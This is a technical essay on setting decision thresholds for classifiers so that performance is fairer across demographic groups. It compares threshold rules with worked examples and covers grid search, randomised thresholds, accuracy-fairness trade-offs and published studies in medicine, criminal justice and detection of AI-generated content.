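
Suppose a classifier serves only group A and a new group D. D has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are truly positive. At every threshold of 0.2 or above, the classifier has the same recall and false positive rate on D as on A.

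D has nine truly negative people for every positive one, so a given false positive rate produces many more false alarms for each true case than in A. D's best threshold is therefore higher, at 0.8 instead of 0.7.

| Rule | Threshold | F1 in A | F1 in D | Between-group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.124 |
| Overall-optimal | 0.7 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.124 |
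| Group-optimal | A 0.7, D 0.8 | 0.810 | 0.585 | 0.112 |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.716 | 0.585 | 0.066 |

The maximum rule now has the smallest spread, and the minimum rule ties for the largest. Group-optimal thresholds make recall and the false positive rate differ between groups, whereas a shared threshold would make both identical across groups. Recall is 0.80 in A and 0.60 in D, and the false positive rate is 0.117 in A and 0.050 in D.

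The ranking depends on which group has the lowest optimal threshold. In the first example, that was B, the group with the lowest attainable F1. In this example, it is A, which has a higher attainable F1 than D, so the minimum rule gives A its best F1 but leaves D below its best.

When scores are calibrated within each group, this reversal cannot happen, at least if we measure spread by the range. Lipton and colleagues showed that each group's optimal threshold is then half its highest attainable F1, so the group where this F1 is lowest always has the lowest optimal threshold. The minimum rule therefore gives that group its highest attainable F1.

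No other group's F1 can fall below that level. Lowering a group's threshold flags more cases, and the new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and twice the share of positives among the added cases. On calibrated scores, that share is at least the new threshold, so twice the share is at least the worst group's best F1. The old F1 is also at least that high, so the average is too. On calibrated scores, the minimum rule therefore maximises the worst group's F1, and its range is no wider than that of group-optimal thresholds. By the same reasoning, the maximum rule's range is no narrower than that of group-optimal thresholds.

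But the choice of rule may matter little when scores are calibrated. For the earlier pair of groups with calibrated scores, whose optimal thresholds were about 0.41 and 0.32, the gap in F1 is 0.18 under both the minimum rule and group-optimal thresholds, and 0.19 under the maximum rule.

### What the worked example implies about the scores

The six rules differ so much in the example because the same score means different things in different groups. Group A's best F1 threshold is 0.7, which suggests that its scores are not calibrated, since the best F1 threshold for calibrated scores cannot exceed 0.5.

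The counts confirm this. In A, 90 people score between 0.6 and 0.7, and only 32 of them (36%) are positive. In B, 24 people score between 0.2 and 0.3, and 10 of them (42%) are positive. In C, 13 people score between 0.3 and 0.4, and 6 of them (46%) are positive. A's scores are too high around its threshold, and B's and C's are too low around theirs.

A team could replace each score with the share of positives among people in the same group and score band. A single threshold of 0.40 on the new scores would then produce the same decisions as the group-optimal thresholds. A's band with 36% positives would fall below the threshold, while B's band with 42% and C's band with 46% would stay above it.

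If the team isn't allowed to use group membership, it can at least see from the counts that no shared threshold on the original scores will suit all three groups. Some bands contain only 13 or 24 people, so a real team would need more data before trusting these percentages.

### Group size

Large groups dominate the overall-optimal rule. Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the groups' F1 scores, where a group's weight is the number of true cases plus the number of flagged cases in that group. Group A has 62.5% of the people in the worked example but 82% of the weight at a threshold of 0.6, while B has 10% of the weight and C has 7%. Lipton and colleagues describe the same effect when a program assigns many labels at once, where performance on rare labels hardly affects the pooled result.

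One remedy is to choose the shared threshold that maximises the sum of the groups' F1 scores. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) used a related method, which kept the thresholds at which a fairness measure was within a tolerance of 0.01, then chose between them by the sum of the racial groups' F1 scores, with each group weighted equally. In the worked example, maximising the sum of F1 scores would give a threshold of 0.3, the same as the median rule.

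Even with equal weights, base rates still have an influence. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels with base rates of 50% and 10%, where the scores carry no information and the best option is to classify everything as positive. The F1 scores are then 0.67 and 0.18, which average 0.42. Classifying the rare label perfectly would raise the average to about 0.83, but doing the same for the common label would raise it only to 0.59. A search based on the average will therefore tend to favour groups with low base rates, because their F1 has more room to rise.

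The mean, median, minimum and maximum rules all ignore group size, so a group of 50 people can influence the threshold as much as a group of 50,000. This keeps large groups from dominating the result, but it also gives the optimal thresholds of small groups, which are the least reliable, as much influence as those of large groups.

How a team defines its groups can also change the result. In the worked example, splitting A into two age bands, each with an optimum of 0.7, would raise the mean from 0.40 to 0.475 and the median from 0.3 to 0.5. The other rules would give everyone the same thresholds as before.

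### One outlying group

The minimum and maximum rules are the most sensitive to an outlying group, since a single group sets the threshold for everyone. This is most dangerous when the classifier ranks that group's cases badly, because its optimal threshold can then be extremely low.

Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they used a program to tag medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. For "Platypus", the best attainable F1 was less than 0.0005, and the best threshold was about 0.0002. The program assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. If the classifier were that uninformative for one group, the minimum rule would apply an equally low threshold to everyone.

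Small groups can produce the opposite error. Suppose a group has 80 people and 8 true cases, and the scores are useless. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.18. Flagging only the person with the highest score gives 0.22 if that person is a true case, which has a one-in-ten chance. The group's best threshold could then be close to the top of the scale, and the maximum rule would apply it to all groups.

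The mean limits any one group's effect on the threshold, especially when there are many other groups. If A's optimum in the worked example were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the mean would rise from 0.40 to about 0.47.

The median would stay at 0.3 in that case, but with only three groups it is still sensitive to an error in one group's optimum. The 0.3 is C's optimum, and if a small sample wrongly put that at 0.9, the median would jump to 0.7. The median resists outliers well only when there are enough groups and most of their optima are close together.

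An outlying group does the least damage under group-optimal thresholds, because a bad threshold for one group affects only that group, though it may affect that group badly.

### The nearest published comparison

*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of choosing thresholds for neural networks that predict deaths in hospital and survival after cancer. One is close to the overall-optimal rule and uses all patients in the validation set, while the other is close to the group-optimal rule and uses each demographic group separately. Both methods take the three thresholds with the highest F1 for the rarer outcome, then choose the one with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average recall of the two classes.

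For predicted hospital deaths, separate thresholds changed precision and recall by less than 0.1 in the larger groups. In smaller groups, such as patients under 30, performance got worse, probably because the thresholds had overfitted the validation data. The breast and lung cancer results followed a similar pattern. Afrose and colleagues concluded that adjusting thresholds was not enough to remove the disparities. Their own method uses whole-group thresholds and retrains the model with extra copies of cases from underrepresented groups.

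This is useful evidence against giving small groups their own thresholds without enough data. It is weaker evidence that separate thresholds make little difference to large groups, because a change of "less than 0.1" can still be large. With the whole-group threshold, recall for in-hospital deaths among Black patients was only 0.50, so a gain of 0.09 would mean identifying almost a fifth more deaths.

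### A minimum rule for urinary infections

*Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* (Iscoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a rule similar to the minimum rule. The study examined 149,449 visits to nine emergency departments in one US health system, where doctors have to decide on treatment before urine culture results are ready.

The model used quick urine tests and the hospital site, but no demographic data, to estimate the probability that the culture would be positive. A patient counted as having an infection if the culture was positive and a language model had found at least one symptom in the doctor's notes. The system diagnosed an infection if the language model had found a symptom and the predicted probability was at or above the threshold.

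The study defined intersectional groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and compared the 19 with at least 2,000 visits each. It lowered a shared threshold one percentage point at a time until, at 28%, the model missed a smaller share of infections than physicians did in every group.

This procedure is a minimum rule with a different target. Each group has a highest threshold at which the model misses fewer infections than physicians do, and a shared threshold that works for all 19 groups has to be the lowest of these. The procedure guarantees each group a minimum standard rather than trying to make groups equal, as the F1 rule does. This is easier to defend because nobody has to get worse results just to narrow the gap.

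At 28%, the model missed 32% of infections overall, compared with 36.6% for physicians. Its false positive rate was 7.8%, compared with 9.1% for physicians, and was lower than theirs in every group. The procedure did not guarantee lower false positive rates, and a less accurate model might have met the target by overdiagnosing every group.

Performance still varied between groups. Iscoe and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For accuracy, it was 0.039 for the model and 0.080 for physicians. For the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive diagnosis in people with and without the infection, it was 0.48 for the model and 0.33 for physicians. The confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. The researchers also tried thresholds of 15% and 42.3%. Whether the model or the physicians varied more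 depended on both the threshold and the measure.

The comparison with physicians may make the model look better than it is. The study counted a physician as having diagnosed an infection only if the records showed an explicit diagnosis or an antibiotic prescription with no other likely explanation. A doctor who suspected an infection but sensibly waited for the culture would count as having missed it. Iscoe and colleagues also chose the threshold on the test data, so they had no separate data to check whether it protected all 19 groups.

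Groups with fewer than 2,000 visits did not affect the threshold. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only 488 visits in total, so all of their intersectional groups were excluded. A lower minimum would have included more groups, but a single unreliable estimate could then have lowered the threshold for everyone.

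## Searching for the thresholds that give the smallest spread

The six rules set thresholds that are good for a group, or for everyone together, without directly minimizing the spread between groups. In the three-group example, the smallest standard deviation of F1 under any of these rules was 0.021, but a shared threshold of 0.1 gives F1 scores of 0.614, 0.607 and 0.608, with a standard deviation of only 0.003.

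That threshold is also very inaccurate. It flags 1,171 of the 1,600 people, and 650 of those are actually negative. Finding a small spread is easy, and most of the effort goes into ruling out thresholds like this one.

### Two ways to write the problem

Let t be the set of thresholds, V(t) the between-group variance of the chosen measure, and P(t) the overall performance, such as accuracy. The problem can take either of these forms:

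- minimise V(t), subject to P(t) ≥ a floor
- maximise P(t), subject to V(t) ≤ a ceiling

The first form suits a team that knows how much performance it is willing to lose, and the reverse form suits one that has decided how large a gap it can tolerate. The reverse form is usually safer because it sacrifices no more performance once the gap is small enough. The first form can lower accuracy substantially, right down to the floor, for a trivial reduction in V.

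### Grid search, step by step

The simplest method tries everything.

1. List T candidate thresholds, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99.
2. For each group, count the true positives and false positives at every candidate, using the validation set.
3. Delete any candidate at which the group fails a floor of its own, such as a recall of at least 0.60.
4. Form every combination of one remaining threshold per group. For each combination, calculate V from the groups' results and overall performance from their summed counts.
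5. Discard the combinations that miss the overall floor, and keep the one with the smallest V. If two are tied, take the one with better overall performance.

If each of K groups can have any of T thresholds, there are T^K combinations. Eight thresholds and three groups give 512, which a computer can check instantly. Ninety-nine thresholds give about 970,000 combinations for three groups and 9.5 billion for five. A shared threshold needs only T checks, however many groups there are.

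*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that makes each check much faster. It sorts each group's cases by score once and keeps running totals of positives and negatives from the highest score down. At each threshold, the positives counted so far are the true positives, and the negatives are the false positives. (The paper's description swaps false positives and false negatives.) Checking a combination then requires adding a few stored counts instead of going through the data again. For n cases, the work grows as T^K + n log n instead of n × T^K.

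The search time still grows exponentially with the number of groups. On a census dataset, the search took 0.04 seconds with two groups, 0.79 seconds with four and 42.9 seconds with five. It is practical for sex or broad ethnic categories, but not for the 19 intersectional groups in the urinary infection study.

If the aim is simply the smallest variance, there is a shortcut. The mean of a set of numbers is the value c that makes the sum of squared deviations from c smallest. The smallest possible V is therefore the smallest value, over all c, of

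(1/K) × Σ (distance from c to the nearest result that group g can reach)²

A team can pick a target F1, give each group the threshold that brings it closest to the target, and repeat this for many closely spaced targets. With 20 groups, 99 thresholds and 1,000 targets, this takes about two million comparisons, whereas a full grid would have around 10^40 combinations. Step 3 has already applied any minimum performance set for each group, but a minimum for overall performance is harder to handle, because whether one group's threshold is acceptable then depends on the other groups' thresholds.

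### Why the search needs a floor

If a classifier flags nobody, recall, F1 and the false positive rate are zero in every group, so the variance of each across groups is zero. If it flags everybody, recall and the false positive rate are 1 in every group, so their variance is also zero. A search that minimizes variance without requiring a minimum level of performance is therefore likely to return thresholds that flag nobody or everybody.

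The floor also has to be on the right measure. In the three-group example, flagging nobody gives an accuracy of 0.669, so an accuracy floor of 0.65 would allow that. When positives are rarer, even a floor of 0.90 may be too low to prevent it.

In *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2026) present FairOPT, an algorithm that gives detectors of AI-written text a separate threshold for each group of texts. The 60 groups are kinds of text rather than protected groups, defined by length, formality, sentiment and the personality trait that a program inferred from the writing. The researchers used 19,117 texts for training and 4,779 for testing, about half of them written by people. They learned the thresholds from the scores of one detector, RoBERTa-large, and tested them on nine detectors.

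FairOPT moves each group's threshold in small steps that raise the group's accuracy, with a penalty when its F1 is below 0.25. It is meant to stop once every group has an accuracy and F1 of at least 0.25 and no fairness measure differs between groups by more than 0.2. It also stops when it reaches its step limit or further steps change little. The gap between groups affects when the search stops but not the direction of each step.

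Jung and colleagues report that disparity, averaged over five measures, fell by 27.4%. Accuracy barely changed, at 0.634 compared with 0.638 for a fixed threshold of 0.5, but F1 fell from about 0.51 to 0.39. All 60 thresholds were between 0.936 and 0.997, so the detectors could flag only texts with very high scores. For RoBERTa-large itself, F1 on one of the three test collections fell from 0.43 to 0.07.

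The detector E5LoRA had an F1 of zero on all three collections, so it caught no AI-written text. The paper reports this as its largest fairness gain, an 85% reduction in disparity. The failure was not visible in the accuracy scores because a detector that flags nothing is right about half the time when half the texts are human. On one collection, E5LoRA's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.49 because it had been doing worse than chance.

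The floor of 0.25 was already low, and the search could return thresholds that missed it. Other terms can outweigh the penalty for missing a floor, and an algorithm that runs out of steps still returns thresholds. The team should check that the final thresholds meet every floor, and treat the search as failed if they do not.

### What a search finds in the three-group example

The table shows the results of a search over all 512 combinations for different targets, along with one close alternative. Recall, false positive rate and precision are listed for groups A, B and C in that order.

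| Target | Thresholds A, B, C | Standard deviation of target | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, no floor | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.98, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.567, 0.125, 0.227 | 0.54, 0.62, 0.57 | 0.723 |
| F1, close alternative | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.050, 0.125, 0.227 | 0.89, 0.62, 0.57 | 0.822 |
| F1, accuracy at least 0.80 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.009 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.050, 0.125, 0.087 | 0.89, 0.62, 0.73 | 0.829 |
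| Recall, no floor | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.117, 0.125, 0.133 | 0.82, 0.62, 0.67 | 0.853 |
| Precision, no floor | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.88, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.213, 0.050, 0.087 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.840 |

The first two rows differ only in group A's threshold. A's F1 is similar in both, 0.693 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.716 at 0.8, because F1 peaks between them, at a threshold of 0.7. But the errors are very different. At 0.3, the classifier misses 8 of A's 400 true cases and wrongly flags 340 people. At 0.8, it misses 160 and wrongly flags 30.

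The floor determines which of these a search on F1 returns. An accuracy floor of 0.80 gives A a threshold of 0.8. So does a ceiling of 0.15 on every group's false positive rate, which would suit a classifier used to impose penalties. If a flag leads to help and the team requires a recall of at least 0.80 in every group, the search returns the first row instead. The team should choose the floor according to the harm each type of error causes.

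Like the minimum rule, both F1 results are pure levelling down. Group-optimal thresholds already give each group its highest possible F1, so a search can only narrow the remaining spread by making at least one group worse. The same is true for any measure that peaks between the extreme thresholds, including accuracy. In the first row, A's F1 is 0.118 lower than under group-optimal thresholds, C's is 0.041 lower and B's is the same. This levelling down is a strong argument against minimising the spread of F1 when separate thresholds are allowed.

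Recall and precision are different because moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. In this example, searching for equal recall happens to return the group-optimal thresholds, which have the best accuracy in the table. A team that had chosen recall as its primary measure could use these thresholds without searching further.

The problem can also be reversed, by limiting the spread and searching for the most accurate thresholds. With a ceiling of 0.02 on the standard deviation of F1, the most accurate thresholds are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, with an accuracy of 0.831. Lowering the ceiling to 0.01 reduces accuracy only to 0.829, but lowering it to 0.005 reduces it to 0.723, because the search has to move A's threshold to the other side of A's peak. That last reduction isn't worth the lost accuracy, since nobody would notice a difference of 0.005 in F1.

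### Exact equality and randomised thresholds

A grid search makes recall nearly equal across groups, but usually not exactly equal. Recall changes in steps as cases cross the threshold, and a group with 50 positives can only have a recall that is a multiple of 0.02.

Choosing at random between two thresholds can give a group a recall between those the two thresholds give. In the example, C's recall is 0.82 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.70 at 0.4. To match B's recall of 0.80, the system can use 0.3 for five-sixths of the people in C, chosen at random, and 0.4 for the rest, since 5/6 × 0.82 + 1/6 × 0.70 = 0.80. In effect, the system flags everyone in C who scores at least 0.4, and those scoring between 0.3 and 0.4 have a five-in-six chance of being flagged.

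Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which implements Hardt and colleagues' method, plots each group's objective, such as balanced accuracy, against the measure that has to be equal across groups. It then picks the single value of that measure at which the average objective, weighted by group size, is highest. If that value falls between two of a group's thresholds, the tool randomizes between them.

The documentation gives an example of a classifier that predicts which patients with diabetes will return to hospital, with equal recall for women and men. Women who score above 0.110 are classified as positive, and those who score between 0.096 and 0.110 are classified as positive at random, with a 37% chance. For men the upper threshold is 0.104, and the chance in the random band below it is only 0.2%, so the band has little effect.

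Equalised odds can require much cruder randomising. Recall and the false positive rate must both match across groups, which ordinary thresholds can achieve only where the groups' ROC curves meet. If one group's curve is higher throughout, the tool worsens that group's results by ignoring some members' scores. In Fairlearn's example by race, the classifier ranks Asian patients best, so the tool ignores the scores of about 45% of them, chosen at random, and classifies each as positive with a probability of 0.511. It ignores the scores of only 7% of patients recorded as Caucasian. The documentation calls this levelling down, and it would be hard to explain to a patient.

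Even with the milder kind of randomising, two people with the same score and group can get different decisions, and one person can get a different decision if the program runs again. Digumarthi, Amin and colleagues (2024) removed the randomising for this reason in *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery*. They used records of 38,581 hip, knee and shoulder replacements at a US health system to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days or need discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. About 16% did. They applied ThresholdOptimizer with equalised odds for gender, Medicare status and Medicaid status, then replaced each group's two thresholds with their average, weighted by the probability of using each.

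They also rescaled the risk scores so that staff could use one cut-off for every group. If r is a patient's score divided by the group's threshold, the new score is r / (r + 1), which is 0.5 for anyone exactly at the threshold. However, the new score is no longer a probability.

Digumarthi and colleagues report that the new thresholds still met equalised odds, but averaging does not guarantee this in general. For group C above, the weighted average of 0.3 and 0.4 is about 0.317. Six of C's positive cases score between 0.3 and 0.4. If all six score above 0.317, recall is 0.82, and if all six score below it, recall is 0.70. Averaging works well when the two thresholds are close together or the scores between them are spread evenly. It also cannot reproduce the random decisions that equalised odds sometimes needs. A team that replaces randomising with an average should measure the gap again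 afterwards, and will probably find a small remaining gap acceptable in exchange for consistent decisions.

### Tools with other objectives

A tool's name is a poor guide to what it optimises, and several tools presented as improving fairness do not minimise the spread in performance across groups.

OxonFair is the most flexible. The user chooses an objective, a constraint and a limit, using any measures that can be calculated from the confusion matrix. The tool searches a coarse grid of thresholds, then a finer one around the best results. It keeps the combinations of thresholds for which neither the objective nor the constraint can be improved without worsening the other, and picks the best one within the limit. A team could use it to maximise accuracy while capping the difference in precision between groups, or while requiring a minimum recall in every group. Delaney and colleagues describe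 such minimum standards as a way to level up. If no combination meets the limit, the tool returns the closest one, so the user has to check whether the limit was met.

GSTAR, an older method, replaces the limit with a price. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, minimise

(overall error rate)² + λ × (squared gaps between the two groups)

The gaps can be in recall, the false positive rate or several measures at once, and a larger λ puts more weight on closing them. With two groups, the squared gap is four times the between-group variance, so this objective minimises that variance with a penalty for errors. To avoid searching a grid of thresholds, Jang and colleagues fit smooth curves to the scores of positive and negative cases in each group. Recall and the false positive rate then change smoothly with the threshold, so a standard numerical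 method can adjust the thresholds step by step. The same method can set one shared threshold, although they point out that this reduces both fairness and accuracy.

This is fast, but the answer is only as accurate as the fitted curves, and small groups may have too few cases to fit them well. λ is also hard to interpret. A manager can say whether a gap of 3 percentage points is acceptable, but not whether λ should be 2 or 5.

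The recidivism study mentioned earlier sets a ceiling on the spread between groups and looks for the best performance below it. In *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) predicted whether convicted offenders in England and Wales would be convicted again within three years. Each of the 346,685 rows in their data represented one offender at one court date between 2000 and 2006. They trained one model for any reconviction and another for violent offences, both without race as an input. They then set thresholds for four racial groups, each time keeping the range of one measure below the ceiling of 0.01.

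| Model | Thresholds | F1 | Range of recall | Range of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | Original | 0.921 | 0.096 | 0.183 |
| Any offence | Equal recall | 0.912 | below 0.01 | 0.253 |
| Any offence | Equal precision | 0.919 | 0.261 | below 0.01 |
| Violent offence | Original | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.163 |
| Violent offence | Equal recall | 0.637 | below 0.01 | 0.191 |
| Violent offence | Equal precision | 0.635 | 0.282 | below 0.01 |

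The search narrowed the spread between groups in the measure it targeted, but in every case the other measure became less equal. For violent offences, the groups' precision-recall curves never met, so no thresholds could have equalised both precision and recall.

F1 for violent offences rose sharply because the search dropped the original requirement that precision be at least 0.85, not because of fairness. That requirement had left recall at only 0.25. With thresholds set for equal recall across groups, precision fell to 0.58 and recall rose to 0.71. Police using the new thresholds would find far more future offenders, but about two in five of the people they flagged would not go on to commit a violent offence. The search should have included a minimum precision to prevent this, because the police would be intervening against these people.

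Verrey and colleagues also say the adjusted models cannot use race explicitly. This is true of the scores, but the decisions do use race, because the system has to know each offender's race to choose a threshold. That kind of difference in treatment is the hardest to defend under the Equality Act.

Another approach is to set each group's threshold to maximise the accuracy of the worst-performing group. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, tested this method, which they call Face-Feature-Max, on detectors of faked face images. They used 14 groups, combining two genders and seven ethnicities that another program had predicted from the faces. A variant, Face-Feature-Discover, works without these labels by sorting faces into 6, 8 or 10 clusters of similar appearance and setting a threshold for each cluster.

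With separate thresholds, this objective does not really need a joint search. Each group's accuracy depends only on its own threshold, so the group-optimal rule already makes the worst group's accuracy as high as possible. That holds only on the data used to choose the thresholds, and the results on test data were mixed:

| Detector | Test | Worst group, original | Face-Feature-Max | Face-Feature-Discover |
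|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Similar images | 0.929 | 0.870 | 0.926 |
| MobileNetV3 | Similar images | 0.917 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Xception | Unfamiliar kind of fake | 0.312 | 0.375 | 0.480 |
| MobileNetV3 | Unfamiliar kind of fake | 0.278 | 0.306 | 0.402 |

On images similar to those in training, Face-Feature-Max lowered performance for the worst-performing group with both detectors. With Xception, only 2 of the 14 groups kept at least their original accuracy, and the gap in recall grew from 0.15 to 0.42. Overfitting is the likely cause. The gains on unfamiliar fakes are larger but of little use, because accuracy remains below 0.5, which is worse than tossing a coin.

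Thresholds chosen for each cluster did better than thresholds chosen for each demographic group in all four tests. Brown and Russell take this as a sign that similar faces share errors that broad demographic categories don't capture. That is plausible, but the clusters may also have done better because there were fewer of them than groups, which would leave more images for choosing each threshold. Their main method, which trains a small neural network to correct the scores using features of the face, beat both kinds of threshold on similar images.

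### Why equal precision is harder

Recall is easy to equalise because it falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises, and with a little randomising every group can reach any value in between. Precision has a narrower range. On calibrated scores, no threshold can take a group's precision below its base rate, which is the precision from flagging everybody, or above the group's highest score. Two groups' ranges may barely overlap, or not at all.

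Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out which decisions benefit the decision maker most when precision must be equal across groups. These decisions still use one threshold per group, but sometimes the people selected from one group are those who score below its threshold.

Suppose a bank profits from lending to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 70%. Group L has 1,000 applicants, all with an 80% chance. Group H has 200 applicants, half with a 95% chance and half with an 80% chance. Lending to everyone in L gives a precision of 0.80. An ordinary threshold in H gives 0.95 if the bank accepts only the stronger applicants and 0.875 if it accepts everyone. To match L's precision exactly, the bank has to lend to H's weaker applicants and turn down the stronger ones. Its only alternative is to refuse everyone in one of the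 groups, and it would lose a lot of business by refusing L.

This rule makes precision exactly equal, but it is clearly unfair. Baumann and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of unfairness within a group. A grid search over ordinary thresholds cannot produce such a rule, though it leaves some gap in precision. More general optimisation software can produce one unless the user adds the condition that, within a group, a higher score never reduces the chance of selection.

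Sufficiency is a stricter condition that requires equal precision and an equal false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who are truly positive. Baumann and colleagues found that simple thresholds are generally not enough to achieve sufficiency, and that all groups but one will have some people passed over in favour of others with lower scores. Their solution assumed continuous scores, but many real systems use a small number of values, such as COMPAS's scale from 1 to 10.

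*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* solves the problem exactly for a finite set of scores, provided they are calibrated within each group. Its method is based on a simple equation. If a group has base rate π and the system flags a share μ of it, with precision p and false omission rate q, then

π = μp + (1 − μ)q

For a given μ, flagging the highest scores first, with randomising at the boundary if necessary, gives the best possible pair of p and q. Mixing that rule with one that flags a share μ of people at random gives worse pairs, down to p = q = π, where the decision carries no information. Repeating this for every μ gives all the pairs that a group can reach. The algorithm then finds the pairs that every group can reach and picks the one that best meets the objective, such as minimising errors.

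For example, suppose people in one group score either 0.6 or 0.1. Flagging the high scorers gives a precision of 0.6 and a false omission rate of 0.1, the best rates possible for this group. In a second group, 20% of people score 0.8 and the rest score 0.05, so flagging the high scorers gives a precision of 0.8 and a false omission rate of 0.05. To match the first group's rates, the system has to follow the scores for two-thirds of the second group and flag one in five of the others at random. In the second group, people with an 80% chance of being positive would then go unflagged about 27% of the time, and people with a 5% chance would be flagged about 7% of the time.

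Sufficiency usually leaves recall and false positive rates unequal. The paper also shows how to find the decisions that satisfy sufficiency while departing as little as possible from equalised odds, and reports that these often perform nearly as well as the best decisions under sufficiency alone. Few organisations could defend the lottery, however. In most cases, it would be better to use ordinary thresholds, accept and state a small gap in precision, and improve the scoring for the group whose cases the classifier ranks less well.

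## What equal performance costs in overall accuracy

Thresholds that make a classifier perform more equally across groups usually change its total number of errors. The total sometimes falls or barely changes, but sometimes the classifier loses most of its usefulness.

### When there has to be a trade-off

Moving any threshold away from the set that minimises total loss from misclassification on a dataset raises that loss, or at best leaves it unchanged. When scores are calibrated within groups, a single threshold for everyone minimises the loss, so moving the groups' thresholds apart raises it.

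Many teams start with a shared threshold on scores that mean different things in different groups. Separate thresholds can improve both accuracy and equality for these teams, as group-optimal thresholds did in the three-group example. They face a trade-off only when no such gains remain.

*Algorithm Design* (2021) works out the trade-off for two groups in terms of their error rates, and *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) summarises the result. The inputs are "group-balanced" if each group has a lower error rate than the other under the decision rule that is best for it. Narrowing the gap between the groups then always means raising one group's error rate to lower the other's. The inputs are "skewed" towards a group if it has the lower error rate even under the rule that is best for the other group. In that case, the gap can keep narrowing past the point where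 the worse-served group has its lowest error rate, but only by raising both groups' error rates.

If the system can use group membership, it can achieve the lowest possible error rate for each group at once. The only way to narrow any remaining gap is then to perform worse for the better-served group. This is why equalising F1 with separate thresholds lowered performance for that group without improving it for the other.

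### Drawing the frontier

The accuracy-equality frontier is the set of threshold choices that no other choice beats on both accuracy and equality. A team can plot it from the results of a grid search.

1. Record overall accuracy and the between-group spread for every combination of thresholds.
2. Sort the combinations from the smallest spread to the largest.
3. Go down the list and keep a combination only if it is more accurate than every one above it.
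4. Plot the ones that remain, with spread on one axis and accuracy on the other.

If the law might rule out separate thresholds, the team should draw a second frontier using only shared thresholds. The distance between the two curves shows how much accuracy the team loses by using one threshold for all groups.

The table below uses the two groups from earlier, which have calibrated scores, identical ROC curves and base rates of 40% and 10%. In this example, each group has 1,000 people and both kinds of error count equally. The first four rows are on the frontier, so each has the fewest errors possible for its gap in recall. The last row is not on the frontier.

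| Gap in recall | Threshold, 40% group | Threshold, 10% group | Recall in each | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81, 0.51 | 205 | 0.897 |
| 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.79, 0.59 | 207 | 0.896 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.76, 0.66 | 216 | 0.892 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.71, 0.71 | 232 | 0.884 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.81, 0.81 | 254 | 0.873 |

Closing the first third of the gap adds 2 errors, the second third adds 9 and the last adds 16. The first step adds few errors because people right at the cost-minimising threshold are break-even cases. As a threshold moves further, it misclassifies clearer cases.

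A shared threshold does far worse here. Lowering it to about 0.08 also reduces the gap to 0.10, but the classifier then makes 446 errors instead of 216.

Equalised odds needs a different method, because exact equality can require randomising. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the decisions with the lowest loss while letting recall and the false positive rate each differ between groups by up to a set tolerance. Solving it for tolerances of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on traces the frontier between loss and equality. In the example they plot, a tolerance of 0.05 removes the need to randomise.

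### Choosing a point on it

If the team set a maximum acceptable gap between groups in advance, it should choose the most accurate thresholds that stay within that gap. Otherwise, it has to ask what narrowing the gap further would achieve, preferably measured by the number of people affected.

In the table, reducing the recall gap from 0.10 to zero finds 5 more true cases in the 10% group but misses 20 more in the 40% group, with almost no change in false positives. One percentage point of recall is four people in the 40% group and one in the 10% group, so equal recall can mean fewer lives or homes saved even when accuracy falls by less than a point. Overall accuracy alone doesn't show which group has the extra missed cases.

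A team should also ignore differences smaller than the uncertainty in its data. If a frontier is drawn from a few hundred cases, two neighbouring points on it may well switch order when measured on the next few hundred.

### What studies have found

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) gave an early and influential estimate in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They used records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute, and trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they tested detained 30% of defendants. They compared one shared threshold with the best rule under each of three fairness constraints, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

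| Constraint | Detainees whom the shared threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Only the middle row is about equal performance, and the shared threshold fell far short of it. That threshold detained 32% of the black defendants who were not later arrested for violence, compared with 14% of the white ones.

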